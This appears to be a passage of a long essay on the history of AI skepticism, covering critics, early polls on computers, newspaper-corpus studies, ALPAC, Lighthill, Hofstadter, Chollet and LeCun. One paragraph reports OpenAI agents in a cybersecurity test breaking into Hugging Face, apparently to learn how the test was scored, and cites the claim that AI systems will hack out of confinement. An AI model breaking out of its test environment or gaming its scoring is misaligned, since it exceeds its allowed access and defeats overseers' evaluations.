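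In *Refusing "Normal Technology"* (2026), Audrey Watters, a critic of educational technology, attacks the essay from the opposite direction. She asks what changed between "snake oil" and "normal", and rejects the suggestion that AI now works as advertised. In her view, "normal" implies that technology always moves toward progress and that people have no choice but to adapt, and predictions of doom imply the same. The charge of fatalism is unfair to Narayanan and Kapoor, who recommend shaping how people use AI. But they focus more on how to adopt AI than on whether to, which is the question Weizenbaum asked.

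### Who counts as a skeptic?

In December 2024 Newton published *The phony comforts of AI skepticism* in his newsletter, Platformer. After attending a conference of engineers and safety researchers, he distinguished "internal" critics, who work on AI and find it dangerous, from "external" critics, who write about it and say that it is "fake and sucks". He argued that AI was real because ChatGPT had 300 million weekly users, technology companies planned to spend $250 billion on infrastructure the next year, and the systems were already useful for tasks such as detecting tuberculosis from the sound of a patient's voice. He wrote that skeptics were focusing on what AI did worst while its builders were improving the best it could do.

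Newton's main example was Marcus, who had published lists of prompts that GPT-2 and GPT-3 failed. GPT-4 answered them all correctly. Marcus told Newton that developers often train new models on the exact examples critics publish, so the models may still miss slight variations. In his reply, *Hard-forked! Casey Newton's distorted portrait of Gary Marcus and AI skepticism*, Marcus added that it was wrong to portray AI skeptics as thinking AI is harmless, since they tend to document its risks. He was right on both points. But he also wrote that models had not robustly solved any of the weaknesses he listed in 2020, including mathematical reasoning, and the mathematics AI has done since then makes that claim untenable.

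Neither of Newton's two camps fits Turner, who thinks that AI works and is making his reading worse, or *AI Snake Oil*, which warns about products that do harm because they do not work. Benjamin Riley's reply, *Who and What comprise AI Skepticism?*, put the programmer Simon Willison among the "Technical AI Skeptics", who think that AI's abilities are worth understanding and enjoy finding its deficiencies. Willison (2024), who uses language models constantly and writes about how to get more out of them, said the description sounded right. Karpf, in *Weighing in on Casey Newton's "AI is fake and sucks" debate*, combined the views differently, arguing that AI is real but the hype is manufactured.

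Part of the quarrel was about reputation. Read's *The AI backlash backlash* describes how people who admitted to using AI, especially in creative work, had drawn intense criticism, and treats Newton's article as an early sign of a reaction against the critics. Calling someone a skeptic in that setting was partly a way of saying which side they were on.

"AI skepticism" has another meaning among people who worry about AI catastrophe. The Effective Altruism Forum's topic page *AI skepticism* defines it as skepticism about arguments that advanced AI poses a catastrophic or existential risk. That definition includes someone who expects superintelligence next year and thinks it will be harmless, but it may exclude Marcus, who wants a dedicated AI regulator.

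### "Science fiction" and "distraction"

People who doubt catastrophic risk often call it science fiction. Thomas Haigh does so in *Artificial Intelligence Then and Now*, the fifth of his columns on AI in Communications of the ACM. He writes that if companies had never renamed their work "artificial intelligence", a warning that large language models will kill everyone would invite the question "how, exactly?" He suggests that the name makes the threat easier to imagine because everybody has seen a Terminator film.

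Haigh's point explains why the warnings sound familiar, but a familiar danger can still be real. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and warned that AI could kill everyone, admitted that this "sounds like science fiction". He saw significance in how often novelists who write about AI conclude that something much smarter than people might take over. That is weak evidence, because novelists choose stories with conflict. A better answer to Haigh's question would describe mechanisms, and part of that answer now exists.

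Matthew Butterick, a lawyer who is suing several AI companies, calls film-like scenarios the "Skynet fallacy" in *Big AI to humanity* (2026). But he finds it plausible that AI systems will hack their way out of confinement, and says this is already happening. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's investigation found that they seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test was scored. The incident fits Butterick's 2024 prediction that a catastrophe was more likely to come from a failure of alignment than from malice. It is still a long way from extinction, and the subtitle of Eryk Salvaggio's review of the year, *Things I Read About AI in 2026*, begins "The year of rogue AI that wasn't".

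Critics also complain that warnings of extinction are advertising. Haigh applies the scholar Lee Vinsel's word "critihype", meaning criticism that inflates its target, to the 2023 statement in which hundreds of experts, many of them senior managers, compared AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Salvaggio quotes the novelist Arundhati Roy, who argues that such warnings help companies raise their valuations, while specific complaints by insiders like Timnit Gebru threaten them. Companies may well benefit from sounding powerful, but the 2023 signers also included academics with no product to sell, and Coxon gave up his job. Motives vary on both sides. Schneier on Security's *AI Risks* (2023) described factions driven by business revenue and national security to speak in "coded language".

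Critics who call fear of extinction a "distraction" argue that it draws attention away from present harms such as discrimination and surveillance. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested this in survey experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain, published in 2025. Headlines about existential risk made people more worried about it but no less worried about immediate harms. The experiments measured opinions, so legislators with limited time might still neglect one problem for the other, though that would not make the risk of extinction any smaller.

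### Retreat or older concern?

According to a table in Haigh's column, critics dismissed twentieth-century AI as "empty hype" and now attack AI as "all-powerful, biased and controlled by big-tech oligarchs". Other rows suggest why. AI used to be mostly academic, funded by governments and rare outside laboratories, so few people had reason to fear its power. It is now mostly commercial, funded by investors and present on every large platform.

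The change is less complete than the table suggests. Haigh calls language models "engines of bullshit" in the same column, after ChatGPT gave wrong advice on six altered versions of a famous puzzle about game-show doors. The worry about power was not new either. Weizenbaum wrote about automated battlefields and mass eavesdropping in 1976. In 1983, he reviewed a pro-AI book in The New York Review of Books and pointed out that one of its authors had cofounded two companies that sold AI software.

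Some critics probably changed their argument. A December 2024 essay, reposted on More Dark Than Shark, a site about the musician Brian Eno, says that generative AI works on very different principles from those philosophers had attacked, so their old case "seems in crisis". It says the remaining critics target killer robots and the industry's dreams of general intelligence. This could mean that critics retreated from their old claim or that new ones arrived, and the essay does not follow any individual from one claim to the other.

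Individual critics mostly did not turn from what AI can do to what it is worth. Bender denied that language models understand text in 2020 and criticized their costs in 2021, and she still does both. Narayanan and Kapoor did change their vocabulary, but they gave a different reason. They said their 2025 essay had become the most influential thing either of them had done, so they decided to write more about the medium term and renamed their newsletter, previously called "AI Snake Oil".

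In 1976 few people had ever talked to a computer, so Weizenbaum's question about machine therapists was hypothetical for nearly all his readers. His argument gained readers decades later. The Guardian (2023) retold his turn against AI eight months after ChatGPT appeared, and The New Republic's *The Inventor of the Chatbot Tried to Warn Us About A.I.* returned to his "underrated" book after OpenAI's head of safety described an emotional conversation with ChatGPT's voice mode. Turner's complaint came from using AI, and he had no earlier claim about its limits to abandon.

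## What do public polls and large collections of text show?

Most people who have doubted AI never published an argument about it. Polls record some of what they thought, and newspaper and magazine archives show which doubts reached a wide audience. Both are better evidence than a few famous quotations, but each has gaps that make it hard to say when one kind of doubt replaced another.

### A helpful tool or a thinking machine?

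In May 1963 interviewers asked 3,000 people, a cross-section of the American public, what they thought of computers. Robert Lee, a sociologist and consultant at IBM, described the answers three years later in *The social implications of information processing*, an issue of the computing trade magazine Datamation. Few people had ever seen a computer, and most knew about them from newspapers and television, but they were fascinated. The usual view was that the computer was a useful tool for business, science and the space program. A second view, that it was a machine that thought for itself, made people uneasy. Lee found that how strongly someone held one view had little to do with how strongly they held the other, so the same person could be both excited and uneasy.

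Lee had expected people to worry about lost jobs, or at least took care to rule that out as the main cause of their unease. People were more disturbed by the idea that a machine could do what only human minds had done, because it made them feel inferior. Turing had guessed in 1950 that people feel this way, but he thought the feeling led them to deny that machines could think, whereas the uneasy people in Lee's survey believed that machines could.

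Unease was highest among people who had nothing to do with computers, lower among educated people who knew someone who used them, and almost absent among people who worked with them directly. The psychologist Ulric Neisser had found the same thing in about 60 users of a computer at MIT, and thought the worry would pass as more people used computers. Lee was less sure, and wondered how people without technical training would react to programs that could adapt and hold a conversation.

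Lee considered the idea that computers were thinking machines false and dangerous, and regretted that the computer industry's enthusiasm might have encouraged it. He wanted the public to understand that programmers did the work and that a computer would produce garbage if given garbage. So in the 1960s a company that sold computers had reason to tell people that computers did not think, and IBM's team said much the same about Deep Blue thirty years later. Lee's article gives no percentages and does not quote the questions, so we cannot learn from it how many Americans thought that computers could think.

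Creative Computing's *Interview* (1976) describes a classroom exercise in which students filled in a form and then put the same questions to an adult. The form, *Computers and Society Questionnaire* (1976), listed 17 statements with five possible answers, from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree". The magazine reported the results in *Survey of Public Attitudes Toward Computers in Society* (1976). Of 300 adults, 72.6% agreed that "Computers are a tool just like a hammer or lathe" and 14.7% disagreed. Of 543 young people, 61.3% agreed and 23.4% disagreed.

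None of the 17 statements is about whether computers think, and someone could reject the comparison with a hammer for other reasons. The magazine's explanation was that young people expected computers to do a wider range of work than adults did. Agreement is just as hard to interpret, since calling something a tool can mean that it is useful, harmless or mindless. What counted as a correct answer is also debatable. About two thirds of the adults agreed that computers are mostly error free, a statement the magazine counted as true. Lee had listed a similar belief, that the computer always gives the right answer, among the public's misconceptions.

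Creative Computing also compared one result with a 1971 survey by Time magazine and a federation of computing societies. In the 1971 survey, 54% of adults agreed that computers dehumanize society by treating everyone as a number. Four years later 37% did, which Creative Computing called a positive shift. This is the nearest thing to a trend in the early polls, but students conducted the later survey by interviewing whichever adults they could find, which may explain some or all of the 17-point drop.

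In 1983 Perry Morrison published a repeat of Lee's survey with students at the University of New England in Australia. Both men used factor analysis, which finds groups of statements that people tend to answer alike. In Lee's data, the group that explained most of the differences between people was about computers as helpful tools, while in Morrison's it was about computers taking jobs and dehumanizing people. A Government of Canada report (1972) on a national survey analyzed six groups, so Lee's finding of two attitudes may depend partly on the statements he included.

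The computer scientist Dianne Martin reviewed the polls and newspaper coverage in 1993. Natale and Ballatore (2017) report in *Imagining the thinking machine* that she concluded that in the 1950s and early 1960s much of the public saw the computer as an "awesome thinking machine". She thought this belief weakened in the early 1970s, when computers reached ordinary workplaces, and was weaker still by the 1990s. That fits Lee's finding that familiarity reduced unease.

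Chatbots may have reversed the effect. In a study of 300 Americans published in 2024, Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming found that 67% thought it at least possible that ChatGPT had some kind of conscious experience, and that people who used it more were more likely to think so. Jacy Reese Anthis and three colleagues reported in 2025 that about one in five American adults had believed in 2023 that some AI systems were already sentient. Both results concern feeling, which is also where the children and adults whom Sherry Turkle interviewed drew the line between people and machines. These results don't show how many people think that AI reasons or understands.

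### Why the polls do not form a trend

| Date | People asked | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1963 | 3,000 Americans, a cross-section | Various statements about computers | Two independent attitudes: useful tool and thinking machine |
| About 1975 | 300 adults and 543 young people, through schools | Are computers "a tool just like a hammer or lathe"? | 73% of adults and 61% of young people agreed |
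| Published 1983 | Students at an Australian university | A repeat of Lee's survey | Lost jobs and dehumanization divided people most |
| 2023 | American adults | Is any existing AI system sentient? | About 20% said yes |
| Published 2024 | 300 Americans | Could ChatGPT have conscious experience? | 67% allowed some possibility |

A trend line through these numbers would be meaningless. The last two surveys were taken within a year or two of each other, but their results are 47 points apart, largely because one counted people who said yes and the other counted everyone who did not rule it out. Differences in wording can therefore easily produce an apparent change over fifty years.

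The samples differ as much as the questions. Lee's interviewers tried to represent the whole country, while Morrison's respondents were all university students. Computers have changed too. In 1963 most people had never seen one and associated them with payrolls and rockets. Someone who agreed in 1975 that a computer was like a lathe could say today that a chatbot is not, without having changed their mind.

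Measuring a trend reliably requires asking the same question, in the same words, of people chosen in the same way, for decades. The surveys of AI researchers have at least repeated their main question since 2016. For the public, a pollster could ask both "Can a computer think?" and "Is a computer only a tool?" and repeat both in later polls. Lee found that the two views were independent, which suggests that some people would say yes to both questions.

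### Did critics keep the idea of a thinking machine alive?

Martin blamed journalists for spreading the idea of the thinking machine and credited computer scientists with resisting it. Natale and Ballatore suspected that scientists had helped spread it too. They collected 1,240 articles from the index of Scientific American and about 600 from New Scientist, published between 1950 and 1975, then chose about 100 from each magazine to read closely. Scientists wrote many of the articles for a broad but educated readership.

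Scientists were among those who promoted the idea. In 1955 the mathematician John Kemeny wrote in Scientific American that there was "no conclusive evidence for an essential gap between man and a machine". Writers regularly borrowed words from psychology and biology. In 1971 New Scientist ran the headline "Japanese Robot Has Real Feeling" above a report about a robot with a sense of touch. Writers also predicted what AI would achieve. In 1964 a contributor was sure that within twenty years a single computer would control the traffic in the busier parts of a city.

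Doubt appeared in the same pages from the beginning. In 1951 the physicist Louis Ridenour calculated that a machine of vacuum tubes as complex as the brain would need a skyscraper to house it, the power of Niagara to run it and all the water of the falls to cool it. His objection concerned vacuum tubes, and better hardware has since removed it. These articles show that the optimists had critics throughout, including in the years when funding was generous, whereas histories of AI usually describe optimism in the 1960s followed by disappointment in the 1970s.

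Natale and Ballatore go further and argue that critics helped keep the idea alive. In their view, a technological myth is a story that shapes how people see a technology, whether or not it is true, and it survives as long as people keep telling it. Disputes attract attention, give editors something to print and bring the story to people who would have ignored a plain description of a computer. They compare AI with parapsychology, the study of supposed paranormal powers, where the sociologist David Hess found that believers and debunkers both sustain a single debate.

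The comparison is suggestive, but the articles cannot show that critics had this effect. Natale and Ballatore did not compare AI with a similar technology that had no critics, or check whether coverage grew after critical articles. Interest may have produced the controversy instead of the other way round. The idea of a thinking machine may also have outlived many rounds of criticism for a simpler reason. Machines kept acquiring abilities that people had thought required a mind, and parapsychology has had no comparable progress.

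They also chose to explain accurate and inaccurate beliefs by the same kinds of causes, a rule that sociologists of science call the principle of symmetry. The rule is sensible for studying how ideas spread, but it means that they did not examine whether the critics were right, or whether any critics revised a claim after seeing what a machine could do.

### Thirty years of The New York Times

Numbers are more useful than close reading for seeing which worries grew. In *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Fast and Horvitz (2017) extracted every paragraph containing "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot" from more than three million New York Times articles published from 1986 to 2016. This gave them more than 8,000 paragraphs. Three paid workers on an online marketplace read each one, rated how optimistic it was about AI and marked which hopes and concerns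 from a list it expressed.

Coverage of AI fell after 1987, reached its lowest point in 1995 and rose sharply from 2009. Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one over the whole period. The concern closest to skepticism was "lack of progress", the complaint that AI was advancing more slowly than expected. It peaked as a share of AI articles in 1988, when the expert-systems industry was failing to deliver what it promised, and then declined, apart from a recent rise. The share of articles expressing fear of losing control of AI more than tripled between the 1980s and the 2010s.

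This is good evidence that the newspaper's readers heard less about AI failing and more about AI getting out of control. The timing of the 1988 peak fits the theory that doubt follows evidence and the theory that doubt follows money equally well, because the products and the funding collapsed together.

The measure of pessimism does not capture much of what a history of skepticism needs. An article saying that AI will never work and an article saying that AI will work and kill us both count as pessimistic, so one view could replace the other entirely without changing the ratio of optimistic to pessimistic articles. The list of concerns also left out the claims that machines cannot think, that their intelligence is not real, and that they only match patterns.

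Fast and Horvitz noticed that many recent articles marked "lack of progress" were describing earlier disappointments, so an article recalling an AI winter could add to the count of doubts in a year when few people had any. The labels also contain errors. Fast and Horvitz accepted a label if a single worker chose it, to avoid missing rare themes. When they checked this rule on concern about military uses of AI, 19% of the marked paragraphs did not express the concern. Requiring two votes removed these errors but lost 41% of the genuine cases. Loss of control came up only 231 times in thirty years, fewer than eight times a year on average, so a few mistakes could noticeably change the figure for a year with few mentions.

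To check that theme, they trained a program on the labels and ran it on Reddit comments from 2010 to 2015, where fear of losing control also rose. They could not extend the study to the years before 1986 because the newspaper's archive offered only short abstracts for that period, and just 40 of those mentioned AI, the first in 1977. The study therefore begins after the main philosophical arguments about "never". It also covers only articles that use one of three search terms, so it would miss work by researchers who had stopped calling it AI.

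### Tool, coworker or digital mind

*Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026) covers the years in which chatbots arrived. The researchers analyzed 371,312 newspaper articles from January 2018 to June 2024 and 1,391,195 posts by verified Twitter accounts up to April 2023. They used a program to group words that appeared in similar contexts. One group from the newspapers contained "lifelike", "humanlike", "avatar" and "boyfriend". One from Twitter contained "destroy", "utopia", "singularity" and "wipe_out".

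Anthis and colleagues used the clusters as prompts in 57 interviews, 30 in 2021 and 27 in 2023, with 44 people who worked in AI. From the texts and interviews, they identified disagreements about how to build AI, whether to speed it up or slow it down, and what kind of thing it is. Views on the last question ranged from a passive tool to a coworker or "digital mind".

In 2023, a participant named Sergio said that describing AI as a coworker was "more a marketing ploy" than a reasonable claim, and that to him it was "still a tool". Another participant, Raymond, would not call a chatbot an entity but was willing to call it "an early proto-entity". Ryan, a researcher at a leading AI company, thought that even a superintelligent system might have no point of view of its own, so you could not put yourself in its place. Ryan questions whether AI would have a real point of view but has very high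 expectations of what it will do, and surveys that place people on a single scale from doubt to belief cannot record both views.

The use of the word "tool" had also changed in a way that counting the word would not show. Lee, who worked for IBM, had used it in the 1960s to reassure a public that was too ready to see a mind in the machine. Sergio used it to resist companies he thought were too eager to advertise their machines as having minds.

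The study by Anthis and colleagues is of little use for counting how often people express doubts about AI. They describe "stochastic parrots" as a popular way of seeing language models and say it appealed to participants who disliked hype, but the remark they quote in support, a complaint that people in the field "just want to predict", does not mention parrots. Before building the clusters, they also removed stop words, the common words that analysts usually discard as uninformative. Standard lists of these tend to include "not", "only" and often "just". Without these words, "It is not thinking, just predicting" and "It is thinking, not just predicting" both become "thinking predicting". Removing stop words is a reasonable way to find out what people are talking about, but it can also remove the words that make a sentence skeptical.

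For the interviews, Anthis recruited people who had signed up for AI events on LinkedIn. Half of them lived in the United States, and all spoke English. Thirteen people took part in both rounds. Interviewing the same people twice is the best way to find out who changed their mind after ChatGPT, but the published quotations show the range of opinion without comparing each person's two interviews.

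Anthis and colleagues give a modern example of criticism helping its target. Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued for many years that companies should stop building advanced AI because it could kill everyone. In 2023 Sam Altman wrote that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to speed up work on general AI, and had been crucial to the decision to start OpenAI. Anthis and colleagues suggest that a message such as "superintelligence is coming, so we need strict regulation" can lose its second half as it spreads, so that investors hear only the first. This example supports part of Natale and Ballatore's thesis, but Yudkowsky thought that AI would be extremely powerful. A critic who called it impossible would have been much less useful to a founder.

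### What happens when the speakers change

All these text studies measure what a publication printed, which depends on whose views it printed. Suppose that in one decade 100 writers publish on whether machines can think. Eighty are philosophers, half of whom say machines cannot, and 20 are engineers, a tenth of whom say the same. In a later decade, 20 are philosophers and 80 are engineers, and each profession is as doubtful as before. The share of writers who say machines cannot think still falls from 42 to 18 percent.

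| | Philosophers who say "cannot" | Engineers who say "cannot" | All writers who say "cannot" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier decade | 40 of 80 | 2 of 20 | 42 of 100 |
| Later decade | 10 of 20 | 8 of 80 | 18 of 100 |

The share saying "cannot" falls from 42% to 18% because sixty philosophers stopped writing about the subject and sixty engineers started. Nobody changed their mind, though a reader who saw only the totals would conclude that doubters had been persuaded.

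A change of speakers can also hide a real change of opinion. Suppose that after the later decade, when 18% said "cannot", the group returns to 80 philosophers and 20 engineers. Over the same period, the share who say "cannot" drops from a half to a fifth among philosophers and from a tenth to a twentieth among engineers. Now 16 philosophers and one engineer say it, or 17% of the group. The total has barely moved, even though both professions have become far less doubtful.

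The remedy is to calculate the figures for both decades with the same mix of professions. If half the writers come from each profession, the first example gives 30% in both decades, which correctly shows no change, and the second gives a fall from 30% to 12.5%. This requires knowing who is speaking, and none of the three studies sorted its texts by the profession of the person expressing the doubt. Fast and Horvitz's workers labeled paragraphs, and a paragraph may contain the opinion of a reporter, a professor or a company.

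### How to count the phrases themselves

Natale and Ballatore counted no phrases, Fast and Horvitz counted themes, and Anthis and colleagues counted clusters of words. A study of skeptics' own phrases would need a different design:

1. Choose publications that have existed for the whole period and follow them throughout, for instance one newspaper, one general science magazine, one philosophy journal and one magazine for computer scientists. Adding new sources halfway would change the speakers.
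2. Find articles about thinking machines by what they describe, so that "electronic brain", "expert system" and "machine learning" count along with "AI".
3. Fix a list of phrases for each of the five kinds of claim before looking at the results, with several wordings for each. Read the sentences around every match, because "autocomplete" used to mean a feature of phones and search boxes, and "bubble" usually has nothing to do with AI.
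4. Record who makes the claim, what that person does for a living, and whether the writer is asserting it, quoting it or attacking it. Gary Marcus using "stochastic parrot" and Sam Altman joking about being one are different events.
5. Report each phrase as a share of the writers on the subject, within each profession, and count a person once a year however often an editor reprints them.
6. Follow individuals who wrote in more than one decade, as Dreyfus did, and compare what they said.

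The fourth step is slow, although language models could now do a first pass and people could check a sample of it. The study would also need about 1,100 writers in each period to detect a fall from 25% to 20% in the share using a kind of claim, at the usual standards of statistical confidence. The New York Times would not have that many for the 1960s or 1970s, so the early decades would have to rely on specialist magazines and journals, whose writers were not typical of the public that Lee's interviewers met.

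## Did skeptics change their words when the evidence changed?

If skeptics respond to evidence, their doubt should grow when AI fails and shrink when it succeeds. The two best-known official reports against AI, published in 1966 and 1973, followed failures. The best evidence of how skeptics respond to successes comes from critics who wrote that they doubted a machine could do something and were still writing when one did it. Such a critic can withdraw the claim, narrow it, switch to another kind of claim or keep it.

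### Machine translation in 1966

In January 1954 Georgetown University and IBM demonstrated a program that translated Russian into readable English sentences such as "The quality of crude oil is determined by calory content." Ten years later the three American agencies funding such research, including the Pentagon and the Central Intelligence Agency, wanted to know how much progress it had made, so the National Academy of Sciences appointed the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), chaired by John Pierce of Bell Laboratories. ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) concluded that nobody had yet achieved machine translation of general scientific text and that "none is in immediate prospect".

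The committee printed four programs' translations of the same Russian article on space biology. One translated "guinea pigs" as "maritime piglets". Another translated "cells of different tissues" as "cages of different fabrics". A program that could not resolve an ambiguous word printed both meanings, so the article listed "onion/bow" among the plants sent into space. These passages read worse than the 1954 sentences because the 1954 demonstration had used simple or selected text.

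ALPAC also had measurements showing that readers of unedited machine output in physics scored 29% lower on comprehension than readers of a human translation and took 21% longer. After a person had corrected the output, comprehension was still 13% lower. Georgetown's own project had resorted to human editors in 1962, and the edited translations took slightly longer to produce and cost more than ordinary translation.

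Part of the committee's argument was that machine translation wasn't needed, because it saw no shortage of translators. The US Employment Service had about 500 translators looking for work and not one request for a full-time translator. The committee did not call machine translation impossible. Victor Yngve, who worked on it at MIT, told the committee he was convinced that fully automatic translation would come, but that the date was anybody's guess. He had already written that the field had reached a "semantic barrier", because a machine would have to understand what it was translating. So doubt had appeared among the people building the programs after they had tried to make them work, as we would expect if skeptics were responding to evidence.

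The committee wanted less money for translation and more for basic research on language. Pierce thought the research deserved $2.5 to $3 million a year. The Academy feared that people would read the report as a case against both translation and research, and printed Pierce's recommendation at the front. Nelson (1967) reported in *Science* that only a few American institutions still had translation projects and that the report might give the field "the wilted elegance of a pressed flower". Pangeanic, a translation company, considers the impact exaggerated because work continued at Wayne State University and elsewhere.

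The forecast was correct. Free translation of web pages reached the public in the late 1990s, and translation good enough for most everyday purposes came about twenty years later. Yngve's condition is harder to judge, because people still disagree about whether the language models that now translate well understand anything.

### Lighthill and the combinatorial explosion

In 1972 Britain's Science Research Council was receiving more and more applications for AI grants. It asked James Lighthill, a Cambridge applied mathematician from outside the field, for an independent opinion. He spent two months reading and talking to researchers. His survey, which Chilton Computing's *Lighthill Report* reproduces, appeared in 1973. It divided AI into advanced automation, computer studies of the nervous system, and a "bridge" between them that Lighthill called building robots. He saw some respectable work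 in the first two but thought the bridge had failed, and he wrote that a general-purpose program "seems as remote as ever".

Lighthill's main explanation was the combinatorial explosion, in which the number of ways to combine a program's stored facts grows far faster than the number of facts. Suppose a program has to find the five facts that together prove a theorem. With 100 facts there are about 75 million sets of five. With 1,000 facts there are about 8 trillion, which makes the search about 110,000 times as long.

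Faster computers help surprisingly little. If each step of a problem offers ten choices, there are 10^20 possible sequences of 20 steps, and a computer that checks a billion a second needs about 3,000 years to try them all. A computer a thousand times as fast could manage only three more steps in the same time. Guessing which choices to skip helps much more. A program that can safely discard eight of the ten choices at each step has about a million sequences left.

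Lighthill knew that some programs guessed well, but he wrote that they did so only because people had built in detailed knowledge of one subject, so the intelligence was human and the program contributed speed. John McCarthy replied in his *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* that researchers had recognized the combinatorial explosion from the beginning and had invented heuristics, or rules of thumb, to reduce it. He added that most researchers expected they would have to work out how to represent knowledge before machines could make much progress in acquiring it themselves. Neither man expected today's programs, which learned to guess from enormous numbers of examples without anyone first working out by hand how to represent what they know.

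In June 1973 Lighthill defended his report against McCarthy, Donald Michie and the psychologist Richard Gregory in a debate at the Royal Institution, which BBC television broadcast as *Professor Sir James Lighthill argues that The General-Purpose Robot is a Mirage*. McCarthy's notes for the debate, McCarthy (1973), *Outline of Debate Presentation*, begin with his main complaint, that Lighthill had not recognized, even as an idea to refute, that AI was the study of intellectual mechanisms, whether in people, animals or machines. McCarthy was right that Lighthill's categories left no room for such a study, but that did not show that the study was going well.

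McCarthy himself did not think AI research was going very well. He complained of the "look ma, no hands" disease, in which someone programs a computer to do something new and publishes the result without explaining how the program works. He wished that inventors of general problem-solving schemes would state their hopes more cautiously. He had also bet £250 that programs would play much better chess by 1978, and he lost. He said he was cautious about chess because master-level play would probably require programs to recognize "chess ideas" as well as search faster. Deep Blue later reached that level mainly by searching faster, so McCarthy, one of AI's founders, had made much the same mistake about chess as Dreyfus.

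| Lighthill's judgment in 1972 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Machine reading of handwriting "appears completely out of reach" | By the late 1990s banks used programs to read handwritten checks |
| Money spent on recognizing ordinary speech was wasted | Dictation software for normal speaking speed went on sale in 1997 |
| Chess masters easily beat the best programs | Correct in 1972, and a computer beat the world champion in 1997 |
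| General systems that learn from a large store of knowledge are unrealistic before 2000 | None existed by 2000 |
| Forecasts of all-purpose machine intelligence in the 1980s, and of superhuman intelligence by 2000, are wild | Neither forecast came true |
| AI will break up into specialties, each close to its own application | It largely did by the 1990s, but language models have since brought many of them back together |

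Lighthill's predictions held up best when he gave a date. He refused to speculate beyond the end of the century, and he was right on the central question that no one would build a general-purpose program by then. His sweeping verdicts on handwriting and speech looked wrong within the 25 years his forecast covered.

Lighthill's report had larger consequences than the evidence alone justified. According to Chilton Computing, it caused British academics and funders to lose confidence in AI for almost a decade. Yet Lighthill had recommended more work on automation and the nervous system, and he had called Terry Winograd's program for conversing about colored blocks remarkable. As with ALPAC, people acted on the report's conclusion and ignored its qualifications.

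### Hofstadter on chess, music and language

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter has changed his mind on record more often than almost any other critic. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), he guessed that no chess program would ever beat everyone unless it had general intelligence. If asked to play, such a program might reply, "No, I'm bored with chess. Let's talk about poetry."

In February 1996, after Deep Blue had won a single game against Kasparov, Douglas Hofstadter told The New York Times: "My God, I used to think chess required thought. Now, I realize it doesn't." He withdrew the claim that chess requires thought before the computer had won a match. His reason was that a machine had won without thinking, so he lowered his opinion of what chess requires without raising his opinion of machines.

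Douglas Hofstadter wrote in 1979 that a program would need to live through something like a human life before it could compose music of real depth. In the 1990s the composer David Cope's program EMI produced imitations of Chopin that fooled trained musicians. Hofstadter was willing to question his theory, and in an essay about EMI he set out the possibilities that frightened him: that Chopin, music or the human mind was shallower than he had thought.

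In 2018 Hofstadter turned to language, showing in The Atlantic that Google Translate could not handle a simple passage about a couple who owned "his" and "her" cars, towels and libraries. French possessives agree with the thing owned, so the program's French translation lost the distinction between his things and hers. He concluded that the program processed text without understanding it, but said that nothing in principle prevented machines from thinking one day. In 2022 he reported in The Economist that GPT-3 gave a date when asked when Egypt had been transported across the Golden Gate Bridge for the second time.

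A year later he gave up the long timeline. In an interview in the summer of 2023 he said he had always thought machines that rivaled people were very far off, and that it was traumatic when "some of your most core beliefs about the world start collapsing". He attributed the change to what the new systems could do. Within weeks he also published an attack on an essay that GPT-4 had written in his voice, which he found glib and false. He was criticizing the essay's worth, and did not revive his old doubt about machines' ability.

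### Chollet and the o3 result

François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, tried to keep himself from changing his test for intelligence later by publishing one in advance. In 2019 he defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, and released a set of puzzles called ARC. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Most people find the puzzles easy. Each one uses a different rule, so memory should not help much.

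The early results supported Chollet. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o about 5% in 2024. That June, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that OpenAI had probably set back progress toward general intelligence by five to ten years, because language models had taken the attention and money that other methods needed.

On December 20, 2024, OpenAI's new model o3 scored 75.7% on the puzzles, and 87.5% with about 170 times as much computing. Chollet announced the result himself and called it a genuine breakthrough. He said that o3 could adapt to tasks it had never seen, which earlier GPT models could not. He also wrote that o3 was not general intelligence, because it still failed some very easy puzzles. He predicted that it would score below 30% on the next version of the test, then in preparation.

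Chollet had withdrawn one claim and narrowed another. He accepted that a machine now showed the ability he had been looking for, but not that plain language models could have it. He suspected that o3 was a different kind of system because it searched through many possible chains of reasoning. Nat McAleese of OpenAI described o3's predecessor as "'just' an LLM trained with RL", putting the skeptics' favorite word in scare quotes. If that also describes o3, the method Chollet had dismissed had passed his test after more training. This part of his defense was weaker than his forecast, because he had labeled his account of how o3 worked as speculation.

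Chollet's forecast held up when OpenAI released o3 in April 2025. The model scored 3% on the new version, against an average of 60% for ordinary people, according to *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Because Chollet had announced the harder test and his expected score before anyone ran it, he meets the standard for honestly moving a test better than most critics. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had passed 50% by December 2025, so the new test remained a barrier to public models for about eight months.

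### LeCun and the table

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, has never doubted that machines will surpass people, but he doubts that language models will. On Lex Fridman's podcast in January 2022, he gave the example of an object on a table, which moves when you push the table. He said that no text explains this, so even "your GPT-5000" would never learn it. Within about a year, language models could correctly say what happens to the object, and they can now explain when it would slide off.

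The example was a prediction about text, and it failed because novels, physics exercises and accident reports describe things on moving surfaces, even if nobody writes the rule down. LeCun kept the broader claim and gave other reasons for it, including his estimate that a four-year-old has received about 10^15 bytes of information through the eyes, roughly 50 times as much as the text used to train a large model in 2024. Children blind from birth are a problem for this argument, because they receive far less visual information and still grow up to reason as well as anyone.

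He also argues that if a model has a small chance of going wrong at each token, a long answer will probably contain an error somewhere, as with the long Tower of Hanoi solutions. The arithmetic is right, but it applies only if a model can never recover from a mistake. Coding models constantly run their own code, see it fail and repair it, and they could not otherwise complete software tasks that take a skilled person a day.

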